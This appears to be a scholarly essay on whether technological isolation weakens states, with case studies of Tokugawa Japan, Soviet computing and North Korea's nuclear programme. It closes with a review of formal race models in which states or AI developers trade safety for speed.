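The usual reason for expecting isolated states to fall behind, and to suffer for it, is competition between states. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of this competition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself, and a state that does this badly leaves itself open to those that do it well. Waltz therefore expected states to imitate the most successful among them, especially in weapons. Applied to technology, his reasoning gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

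1. States compete, and no higher authority protects the losers.
2. Some technologies give the states that use them a decisive edge.
3. States that do not adopt these technologies lose wealth, territory or independence.
4. States therefore either adopt them or decline.

Isolation is not on this list. To conclude that isolated states fall behind, one must also assume that closed borders slow adoption. They may not, since a closed state can sometimes buy, steal or reinvent what it needs. Also, if competition were strict enough, it would soon destroy isolated states or force them to open up, and hardly any would be left to study.

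The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a qualified version of the argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes societies more than their choices shape technology. Its critics reply that people can and do reject technologies. Dafoe argues that societies that adopt technologies useful in war or trade tend to gain at the expense of those that reject them. He calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. He thinks both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Politics and accident may decide which technologies one country uses over a few decades, but competition has more time to affect the outcome across many states and several centuries.

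This condition is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to test. If a backward state survives for a century, the argument's defenders can always reply that a century was too short.

Competition can also fail to start. Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the eighteenth century, although the technology came from China and armies across Eurasia had used it expertly. Historians have often credited Europe's rivalries, but in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* Hoffman argues that competition cannot explain why Europeans took the technology further than anyone else. He models war as a tournament in which rulers spend resources to win a prize.

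In a simple version of such a model, two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*. Each pays *b* to enter, chooses an amount of military effort at a cost of *c*₁ or *c*₂ per unit, and wins with a probability equal to his share of the total effort. Each raises his effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected winnings. Ruler 1's share is then *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and his expected gain is *P* times the square of that share, minus *b*. If their unit costs are equal, each wins half the time, and both enter as long as *P* is at least 4*b*. If one pays twice as much per unit as the other, he wins only a third of the time and stays out unless *P* is at least 9*b*. So for a prize worth 6*b*, equal rivals fight, but a ruler with twice his rival's unit cost stays out. If armies improve their weapons mainly by using them against each other, progress then stops on both sides.

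Even where states do fight, the better technology may not win. The political scientists Bendor and Shapiro argue that chance affects the evolution of the international system more than it affects other areas of policy. One reason to expect this is that major wars are rare. A backward state with a 40 per cent chance of winning each war would win at least two out of three about 35 per cent of the time, but it would win most of 101 wars only about 2 per cent of the time. Firms compete for customers every day, so their situation is closer to the 101 wars.

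### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

The best statistical evidence on the argument concerns whether governments adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, try to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They start from the fact that a country's existing industries press its government to block new technology, which it can do with import restrictions, monopolies or safety standards that nobody can meet.

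In their model the government chooses how much support to give a new technology, a number *s* between 0 (blocking it) and 1. Firms dislike the technology, consumers like it, and both reward the government for policies that suit them. Leaving out a term that does not depend on *s*, the government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

(3/2)*τ* *a*(*s*) + *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*)

where *a*(*s*) is how much the technology helps in disputes with other states, and *F*(*s*) and *C*(*s*) are what firms and consumers get from it at home. The 3 is there because the government, the firms and the consumers all want the country to come through its disputes. The competitiveness of the international system, *τ*, is higher when disputes are more likely and when states are more equal in strength. A higher *τ* gives the first term more weight, so the government supports the technology more even if firms dislike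 it as much as before.

To test this, Milner and Solstad extended Comin and Hobijn's data to cover 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, and stopped counting a technology once the country that used it most began to give it up. To measure how concentrated power was, they averaged each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. Their index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything.

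Adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the average adoption rate rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over 20 years, a technology's use would grow 2.3-fold at the lower rate and almost threefold at the higher. The effect was about 20 per cent larger when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines. This supports their explanation, because those technologies are of little use against a foreign enemy.

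The estimate is less certain than its 82,567 observations suggest, because concentration has only one value for each year. Milner and Solstad also averaged the data into 188 yearly observations, and the relationship was still strong. In the yearly data, earlier changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but earlier adoption did not help predict concentration. This is useful evidence about which came first, because new technology also redistributes power between states, but the tests looked back only four years.

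Openness to trade may explain part of the apparent effect of rivalry. Concentration fell for much of the period from the 1850s to the 1880s, and in many of those years European states were also cutting tariffs, most famously in the Anglo-French treaty of 1860. The main tables control for war, type of government and the use of technology in nearby countries, but not for openness to trade.

Milner and Solstad compare periods, and they say they do not explain why one country adopts technology faster than another. They did not measure isolation or follow what happened to countries that lagged. Their results support the idea that governments respond to rivals, but do not show that rivals punish governments that fail to respond.

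Sweden is Milner and Solstad's example of a government under pressure. For more than 25 years its parliament had refused to pay for railways, and Count Adolph von Rosen had twice failed to build them with private money. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out, more than a thousand miles away, and parliament soon approved large public spending on railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared the lines to fortifications. In the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of the government's revenue. People had long known that trains could move troops, so the war must have changed how much politicians cared about defence.

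A war between great powers in Europe seems a more likely cause of their sudden change of mind than the worldwide distribution of power. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by the average estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year.

### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry anchored four American warships near Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had restricted foreign contact for more than two hundred years.

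Japan had once been quick to adopt foreign weapons. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades rival lords were using them by the thousand in civil wars. Historians dispute how much difference the guns made. According to *Guns and Government*, a comparison of Europe and Japan, critics of the view that gunpowder drove political and military change have raised specific objections but have not agreed on another explanation. The Tokugawa family won the wars, ruled as shoguns from 1603 and destroyed its last major rival in 1615.

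In the 1630s the shogunate banned its subjects from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, and they had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and some goods arrived through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, so Japan was never completely closed. The shogunate also controlled gunmaking. Villagers still used guns to scare animals away from crops, but Japanese smiths went on making matchlocks long after European armies had changed to flintlocks.

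In Milner and Solstad's model, opposition to new technology comes from firms, but in Japan the government had its own reason to oppose better guns. Once the shogun had united the country, he had no remaining rival for the tournament's prize and no foreign enemy within easy reach, so a better gun was more likely to help a rebel than to stop an invader.

Nobody conquered Japan in those two centuries, although its weapons fell steadily further behind. The sea and the distance from Europe protected it. Geldenhuys describes the young United States in a similar position, weak in arms but far from the European powers, which had more urgent concerns. Distance allowed both countries to be militarily weak without being conquered, but the Americans kept trading with Europe and did not fall behind as Japan did.

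Japan's protection from foreign powers was weakening well before Perry arrived. In 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag, seized two Dutchmen and left with the supplies it demanded, because the garrison was too weak to stop it. Perry came in July 1853 with two steamships and two sailing ships, and returned with a larger squadron in February 1854. The treaty he obtained in March opened two ports where American ships could take on supplies. A trade treaty followed in 1858, and general trade began in 1859. Under these agreements and later ones, Japan could not set its own tariffs freely or try most foreigners in its own courts. It kept its government and nearly all its territory, but it did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

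The economists Bernhofen and Brown used Japan's sudden opening to estimate what isolation had cost the country. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), they calculated that Japan would have needed extra real income of at most 8 to 9 per cent of GDP in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed if it had been trading.

The figure is an upper limit because producers in a competitive economy choose the most valuable output they can make at current prices. Let *p* stand for prices before the opening, *q*₀ for what Japan produced then, *q*₁ for what it would produce with trade, and *m* for imports minus exports. Japan consumed *q*₀ when closed and would consume *q*₁ + *m* with trade, so the gain, valued at the old prices, is *pm* + (*pq*₁ − *pq*₀). Producers chose *q*₀ at the old prices, so *pq*₁ cannot be more than *pq*₀, and the gain is at most *pm*,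 the value of net imports at those prices. Bernhofen and Brown could calculate *pm* from historical records of trade and prices.

A gain of 9 per cent equals a little over four years of growth at 2 per cent a year. By the usual estimates, British income per person in 1850 was about three times Japan's, so the gain from trade would have raised Japan from about 33 per cent of the British level to about 36 per cent. But the calculation holds Japan's technology fixed. If isolation did serious damage, it did so by keeping out knowledge, and this method does not count that loss.

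*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), by the economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein, examines how Japan acquired that knowledge. They argue that people could absorb the new industries only if they could read about them in their own language. This was difficult in Japan because Japanese often had no words for the machines and processes. The shogunate set up an institute to study and translate Western books in the 1850s, and the Meiji government, which replaced it in 1868, sponsored translation on a much larger scale. The economists found that, worldwide, only countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge shifted towards the industries that could benefit from patents. Japan made this shift only after it had as much technical writing in Japanese as Germany had in German in 1870.

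The Ottoman Empire traded with Europe throughout the Tokugawa period and opened its markets further in 1838, yet it also failed to industrialise with the West. Open ports were therefore not enough to bring about industrialisation. Isolation does not explain all of Japan's lag in 1853, because most countries that had not isolated themselves lagged too.

A foreign threat was not enough to bring about broad reform either. China lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842, 11 years before Perry's arrival in Japan, but it did not reform as broadly as Japan did. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) argues that outside threats push small states towards centralisation and modernisation but make conflicting demands on large ones. For example, a government with several distant frontiers may need to leave money and soldiers with regional commanders, which makes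 national reform harder.

Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, both within about fifty years of Perry's arrival. So its isolation had not led to its being conquered or left it permanently behind.

### Soviet rockets and Soviet computers

The Soviet Union completely accepted the argument from competition. In 1931 Stalin said that the country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced ones and would go under if it did not catch up within ten years. Foreign engineers helped design its new steelworks and tractor factories. The country survived the German invasion that began in 1941, tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and reached nuclear parity with the United States in the early 1970s. By the 1980s it was producing 80 per cent more steel and 78 per cent more cement than the United States (Chan 2015, *Fallen Behind*).

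By the late 1980s the Soviet Union was about 20 years behind the United States in computing. Soviet physicists were working with machines like the CDC 6600, which Americans had used two decades earlier. In 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers, while the Soviet Union had 10,000. The Agat, a Soviet copy of the Apple II home computer, cost about $3,600, or three times the American price.

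The Soviet Union had not started so far behind. A group in Kiev finished a prototype called the MESM only four years after the first American computers, and Soviet designers went on to build a successful line of mainframes. But in the late 1960s the government decided to base a common family of computers for the Soviet bloc on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Chan says the military pressed for this. The plan was attractive because machines compatible with IBM's could run software already written for the System/360.

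Chan regards the decision as a trap. Soviet engineers had to obtain each Western machine, often through the KGB, and work out how it had been built. By the time they had done so, a newer one was on sale. The country also came to depend on Western equipment for its chips. Chan cites an American intelligence estimate that, without Western technology, Soviet output would have been 25 per cent lower for simple semiconductor devices and more than 90 per cent lower for large-scale integrated circuits.

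Copying by itself does not explain the lag. The Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers and became two of the world's largest manufacturers. Fujitsu could invest in and work with Amdahl, an American company whose founder had been the chief architect of the System/360. Soviet engineers had no such help. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc, so the Soviet Union's isolation was partly imposed by other countries.

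Chan puts most of the blame on the Soviet system itself. The armed forces took 15 to 25 per cent of national product, compared with an American peak of 6.6 per cent in the 1980s, and secrecy kept military inventions out of civilian factories. Managers' bonuses depended on the gross value of output, including the materials that went into it. A machine containing 60 roubles of materials and 40 roubles of work counted as 100 roubles of output. A manager who halved the materials would reduce that to 70 and put his bonus at risk. If he raised production instead, the planners gave him a higher target.

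The rulers also restricted access to typewriters, photocopiers and computers because they feared that people might use them to spread forbidden writing, a risk that rockets did not pose. Ideology harmed some sciences too. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology suffered badly. Ideologues had also attacked the theory of relativity as bourgeois, but physicists were safer because the government needed them to build the atomic bomb.

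This difference between fields is the best evidence on what isolation did. The Soviet Union led in rockets and lagged in computers, so isolation alone cannot explain either result. The state was the only customer for rockets, and it could assign the best engineers to them and accept enormous costs. Computing improved fastest where millions of users bought machines and wrote programs for them. Isolation probably did more harm in computing because it cut Soviet designers off from those users as well as from foreign science, but bad incentives inside the country would have slowed them even with open borders.

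### North Korea's bomb

North Korea is much poorer and more closed than the Soviet Union was. In the 1950s, the North had more heavy industry than South Korea. South Korea's central bank now estimates the North's income per person at about one-thirtieth of the South's. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people.

Comparing the two Koreas does not show the effect of isolation alone. They shared a language, a culture and a government until 1945, but the North then adopted central planning and one-family rule along with its policy of self-reliance, while the South adopted private ownership and exported to the world. The North's famine also had several causes. Floods and collective farming contributed to it, and so did the loss of cheap fuel and other Soviet support after 1991. That loss hurt the North because it had depended on its allies more than its slogans of self-reliance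 implied.

Bad institutions may also have caused the isolation, since a government that stays in power by controlling information has reason to keep out foreign broadcasts, travellers and the open internet. Competition with other states gives such rulers little reason to open up unless one of them invades.

Nuclear weapons fit this strategy well, since a small number of closely supervised scientists can build them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal but then suspended it, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea declared its withdrawal from the treaty, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first bomb.

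North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 61 years after the United States, which is a long adoption lag. The explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, compared with about 15 kilotons for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017, yielded well over 100 kilotons by most estimates, and two months later the country launched a missile with enough range to reach much of the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025.

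North Korea had foreign help. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor in the 1960s and trained North Korean scientists. The reactor that made plutonium for the first bombs followed a 1950s British design, and Britain had published details of it. North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt and copied them. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuges for enriching uranium. A country closed to ordinary trade can therefore still get the foreign knowledge it wants most. The United Nations imposed sanctions after the 2006 test and tightened them repeatedly, but by then solutions to the main technical problems were decades old.

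North Korea survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China from 1961, and much of its artillery was close enough to the border to shell Seoul. South Korea was far richer and technically more advanced, but it had strong reasons not to attack. Isolation reduced North Korea's income, but the country kept its territory and independence.

### The weakest premise

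The premise that some technologies give a decisive edge holds in some conflicts but not others. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 of its own men. But the United States had better technology in Vietnam and still lost. The next premise, that states which do not adopt such technologies lose wealth, territory or independence, is weaker.

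Comin and Hobijn's work on adoption lags supports that premise as it applies to wealth, and North Korea and the later Soviet Union both suffered heavy economic losses from falling behind. The premise often fails for territory and independence. Waltz himself observed that few states die, whereas many firms do. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear, and that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. A state's location, and whether other states tolerate conquest, may therefore matter more to its survival than how modern its economy is.

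A state can also defend itself without modernising its economy. Ethiopia had almost no industry in the 1890s, but Emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of modern rifles from Europeans, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and conquered Ethiopia within a year, although Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941. Imported rifles had gained Ethiopia almost forty years, and Japan had been safe for more than two hundred without keeping up at all, though a defender of the argument could fairly say that competition caught up with both countries in the end.

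The claim that states must adopt new technology or decline is therefore too simple. A government can keep out most modern technology, leave its people poor and still hold its territory for generations, particularly if it has a strong ally, a sea that protects it or one effective weapon. Competition does not reliably remove such states, so they can trouble other countries for a long time, and anyone who wants to limit a dangerous technology has to plan for them.

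## Do trailing states take more risks? Race models and an experiment

A state that is far behind can still build a dangerous weapon, as North Korea did. Economists and political scientists have mostly used mathematical models of races to study whether being behind also makes a state more careless. In these models, a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and a disaster harms everyone.

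### How a close rival makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones build on. The teams in the model are AI developers, but they could equally be states. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' carelessness does no direct harm, because they never finish.

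Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a shared disaster. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that if *e* is 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

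Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. It can also win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Winning is worth more whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can choose full safety and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20 per cent.

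The trailing team in this example never wins, but it makes the race dangerous when it is close enough to keep the leader from slowing down. The risk is greatest when the two teams are level and disappears when the trailing team is far behind. A third team well behind the other two adds no risk, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in second place.

Extra teams raise the average risk if nobody knows in advance which will be strong, because the two strongest are then more likely to be close in capability. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity at 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI firms using a different model, in which dividing the same total resources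 among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

Weak teams are more careless than strong ones when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1, where *c* is its capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with a capability of 0.3 chooses only 0.2. But the stronger team still wins, so this carelessness leads to disaster mainly when both teams are weak.

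### Deploying now or waiting to learn

The teams in that model choose once. A real laggard can also wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on races between states, include this choice. Their race goes as follows:

1. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. A typical race has the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In every round, each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.
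2. Both states see each other's level, and each decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state can deploy any version up to its own level. A stronger version is more likely to win, but a version at the limit of the state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one it understands well.
3. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fizzle. If it fizzles, the race goes on. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version gets the first try.
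4. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology. Its version never fizzles and never causes a disaster, so a state that reaches this level first is sure to win if the race is still on.

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is again between 0 and 1, so a state always prefers defeat to disaster.

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a laggard gambles only if it is both capable and highly hostile. A moderately hostile laggard would lose too little from defeat to justify the risk, and one with a very weak version of the technology would have almost no chance of winning.

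Catching up can make a hostile laggard safer. At level 2 it can deploy a version as strong as its previous best with a smaller chance of disaster, because it now understands that version better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners who are even have a good chance of winning honestly and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating.

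The formal result depends on the product *e*(1 − σ), where σ is the chance that the basic, level 1 version fizzles. In the table, δ₁ is the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys a version one level below its knowledge. The threshold τ depends on the other numbers in the model.

| *e*(1 − σ) | What the laggard does while behind | More dangerous position |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ₁ or less | Waits | Neither, since both wait until the technology is safe |
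| Between 2δ₁ and τ | Waits, but deploys if it catches up | A tie |
| Above τ | Deploys at once | A gap |

Stafford and colleagues proved this for cases where δ₁ is small, the risk of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is moderate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely. When the model allows several outcomes, they report the least dangerous one, so the outcome among real states could be more dangerous.

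In the 2013 model a close race is always the most dangerous kind, but in the later model a gap can be worse if the laggard is hostile and capable. The results differ because states in the later model learn to make the technology safer as they wait, and because a laggard sometimes wins.

### A simplified case: one try before the leader wins

The laggard's choice is easier to see in a simplified version of the race. Suppose the laggard has only one chance to deploy, after which the leader is sure to win. The full model has more rounds and lets the leader respond.

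Let δ be the chance that the laggard's attempt causes a disaster and σ the chance that it fizzles. The attempt wins with probability 1 − σ − δ. If the laggard waits, it loses and gets −*e*. If it gambles, it gets −1 with probability δ, −*e* with probability σ and 0 otherwise, for an average of −δ − σ*e*. Gambling is better when

*e*(1 − σ) > δ

If σ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, a laggard that gambles has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and it gambles if *e* is above 0.4.

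| Enmity | Payoff from waiting | Average payoff from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.35 | Wait |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.50 | Gamble |

If the laggard is further behind and its attempt comes to nothing 70 per cent of the time, its chance of winning drops to 10 per cent. The enmity it needs to make the attempt worthwhile rises to about 0.67, so a laggard with enmity of 0.6 would wait.

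The laggard's gamble also harms others. At *e* = 0.6, it raises the laggard's average payoff by 0.1 but lowers the leader's from 0 to −0.38, because the leader now faces a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of defeat. A disaster would hurt other countries too, but these payoffs don't include their losses. The gamble also gives the leader a reason to hurry. If the leader could win at once with a version that had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, its average payoff would be −0.1, which is better than letting the laggard try. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders in the full model sometimes take extra risks for this reason. A real leader might attack or sabotage the laggard instead, which the model does not allow.

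Better safety research can increase the total risk in this situation. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and the basic version fizzles half the time. The laggard can then hold back only if a deployment at the limit of its knowledge carries more than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster (15 per cent under the simplified rule). Research that lowered the chance from 18 to 16 per cent would lead both states to deploy their strongest versions straight away, and the total risk would rise. The problem is smaller when enmity is high, because the states are then more likely to be deploying their strongest versions already, so making those versions safer reduces the number of disasters.

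Nobody has measured enmity between any two governments on the model's scale, so we cannot use the model to predict whether a particular trailing state, such as China in AI, would gamble. The model does suggest that a government would take more risks if it came to fear the leader's victory more, even with the same technology, or if its early versions of the technology became more likely to work.

### When it helps to know a rival's position

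States in the working paper always know how far ahead or behind they are. Governments often do not, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined what difference that makes. They kept the trade-off between speed and safety from the 2013 model but added luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities after subtracting what each gives up for safety, state 1 wins with probability

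1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when each extra effort brings a predictable gain. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, since cutting corners is then more likely to bring victory.

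Learning a rival's position can lower or raise the risk of disaster. If the states discover that they are far apart, the trailing state has less reason to cut corners and the leader can be more careful, but if they discover that they are close, both cut corners to get ahead. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, knowing the rival's position makes disaster less likely when *m* is below about 6 and more likely when it is above. The harm from discovering a close race grows with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners.

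The effect also depends on how much natural capability matters compared with corner-cutting. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which the higher score always wins. Its formulas give the following average risks for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| Range of capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 19% | 23% |

Corner-cutting can make up for most differences in capability when the range is narrower, so weak teams that do not know their rival's strength take large risks. With the wider range, two weak teams are less likely to face each other, and most of the remaining danger comes from teams that know they are close in capability.

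In the 2013 model and the basic version of the model with luck, only the winner's project can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined a version in which the loser's tests can cause one, as might happen with pathogens that could escape from any laboratory. A state's own caution then protects it less, because its rival could also cause a disaster, so both states take fewer precautions. The average risk was highest when winner and loser contributed equally to it. A trailing state with no prospect of winning can therefore still add to the danger if its experiments are themselves hazardous.

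Their historical example of a laggard that took risks is the United States, which wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States built more than 1,000 by 1965. The episode supports the idea that fear of being behind speeds up an arms race, whether or not the fear is justified. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a larger arsenal does not show that engineers took fewer precautions with each missile. The Americans also kept building long after they knew they were ahead.

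The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, matches the models more closely. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay to allow more calculations and tests. Colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, although Germany was far from having one. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so a race with Germany cannot explain why the Americans went ahead with it.

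Emery-Xu and colleagues also use their model to explain why most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons. In their account, everyone knew how far behind these countries were, so racing would have been futile, and only very high enmity would make a weak state such as North Korea try. North Korea does not fit this kind of race well, because it did not need to be first. Its weapons could deter an attack even though they came decades after the American ones. Race models usually have one prize, so they predict that distant laggards will give up. If a late weapon is still useful, a distant laggard may keep trying, and it may have many years to do so.

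### Laggards that race while the leader holds back

Two papers from 2026 ask what happens if the leader wants to slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not had peer review, model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They mean by this an AI system that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Four variables determine the choice:

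- the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a gain of 1 from winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether anyone can build such a system and how much capability it would take.

A state that pauses is fully safe, while a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, or a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As in the 2013 model, safety slows a state down, but a front-runner with a large lead can pause and still have a good chance of winning.

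Roussel and colleagues found four regions. In the first, both states pause because they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. In the second, both race because they fear a catastrophe less than a rival's victory. In the third, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so, as in the assurance game. In the fourth, which they call "Subversion", the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake.

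A rough calculation shows how much such a laggard would have to fear catastrophe before it chose not to race. If it can win only by racing, its average payoff from winning is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, while losing to a careful front-runner gives it 1 − *W*. Racing is therefore better than losing if *C* is below about 5.7 when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), or below about 3.7 when *W* is 0.7.

A higher *C* has the same effect as lower enmity, because enmity is measured by how bad a rival's victory would be relative to the shared disaster. In the units of the earlier models, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). With *W* at 1, raising *C* from 1 to 4 cuts enmity from 0.5 to 0.2. As in Conitzer's games, a greater fear of disaster favours restraint, even if the governments are no friendlier than before.

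The 15 per cent figure is less secure than the algebra. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes, and earlier surveys that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. None of these numbers estimates how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, which is the quantity the model uses. In the rough calculation with *W* at 1, reducing the racing risk from 15 to 5 per cent would raise the limit on *C* from 5.7 to 19, and increasing the risk to 30 per cent would lower the limit to 2.3.

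In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a follower also races while the leader holds back, but its racing can be harmless. The model has two profit-maximising firms, each of which chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk grows or stays the same as the AI gets further ahead. The less advanced firm adds no risk of its own.

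Fudenberg and Koh studied a strategy they call pacing. If the leader is at the limit of what safety research can handle and waiting is worthwhile, it slows to speed *g*. The follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and then both continue at speed *g*. The leader gives up its lead but avoids a disaster.

Whether firms will do this depends on the danger from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single constant rate of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. There are two thresholds:

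- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race. The extra growth from racing together is worth more to them than safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.
- Between the two, both pacing and racing are equilibria.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in between, with a disaster rate of 0.9. A leader that expects its rival to race for ever gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although slowing down would lower its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent and both firms would do better if they paced together.

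Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop AI internally for some time before its rival sees the result can build a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. *Racing to the Precipice* found the opposite for some races, in which rivals were safer not knowing each other's position. The results differ because firms here can respond to what they see, so they can use information about their rivals to reward restraint.

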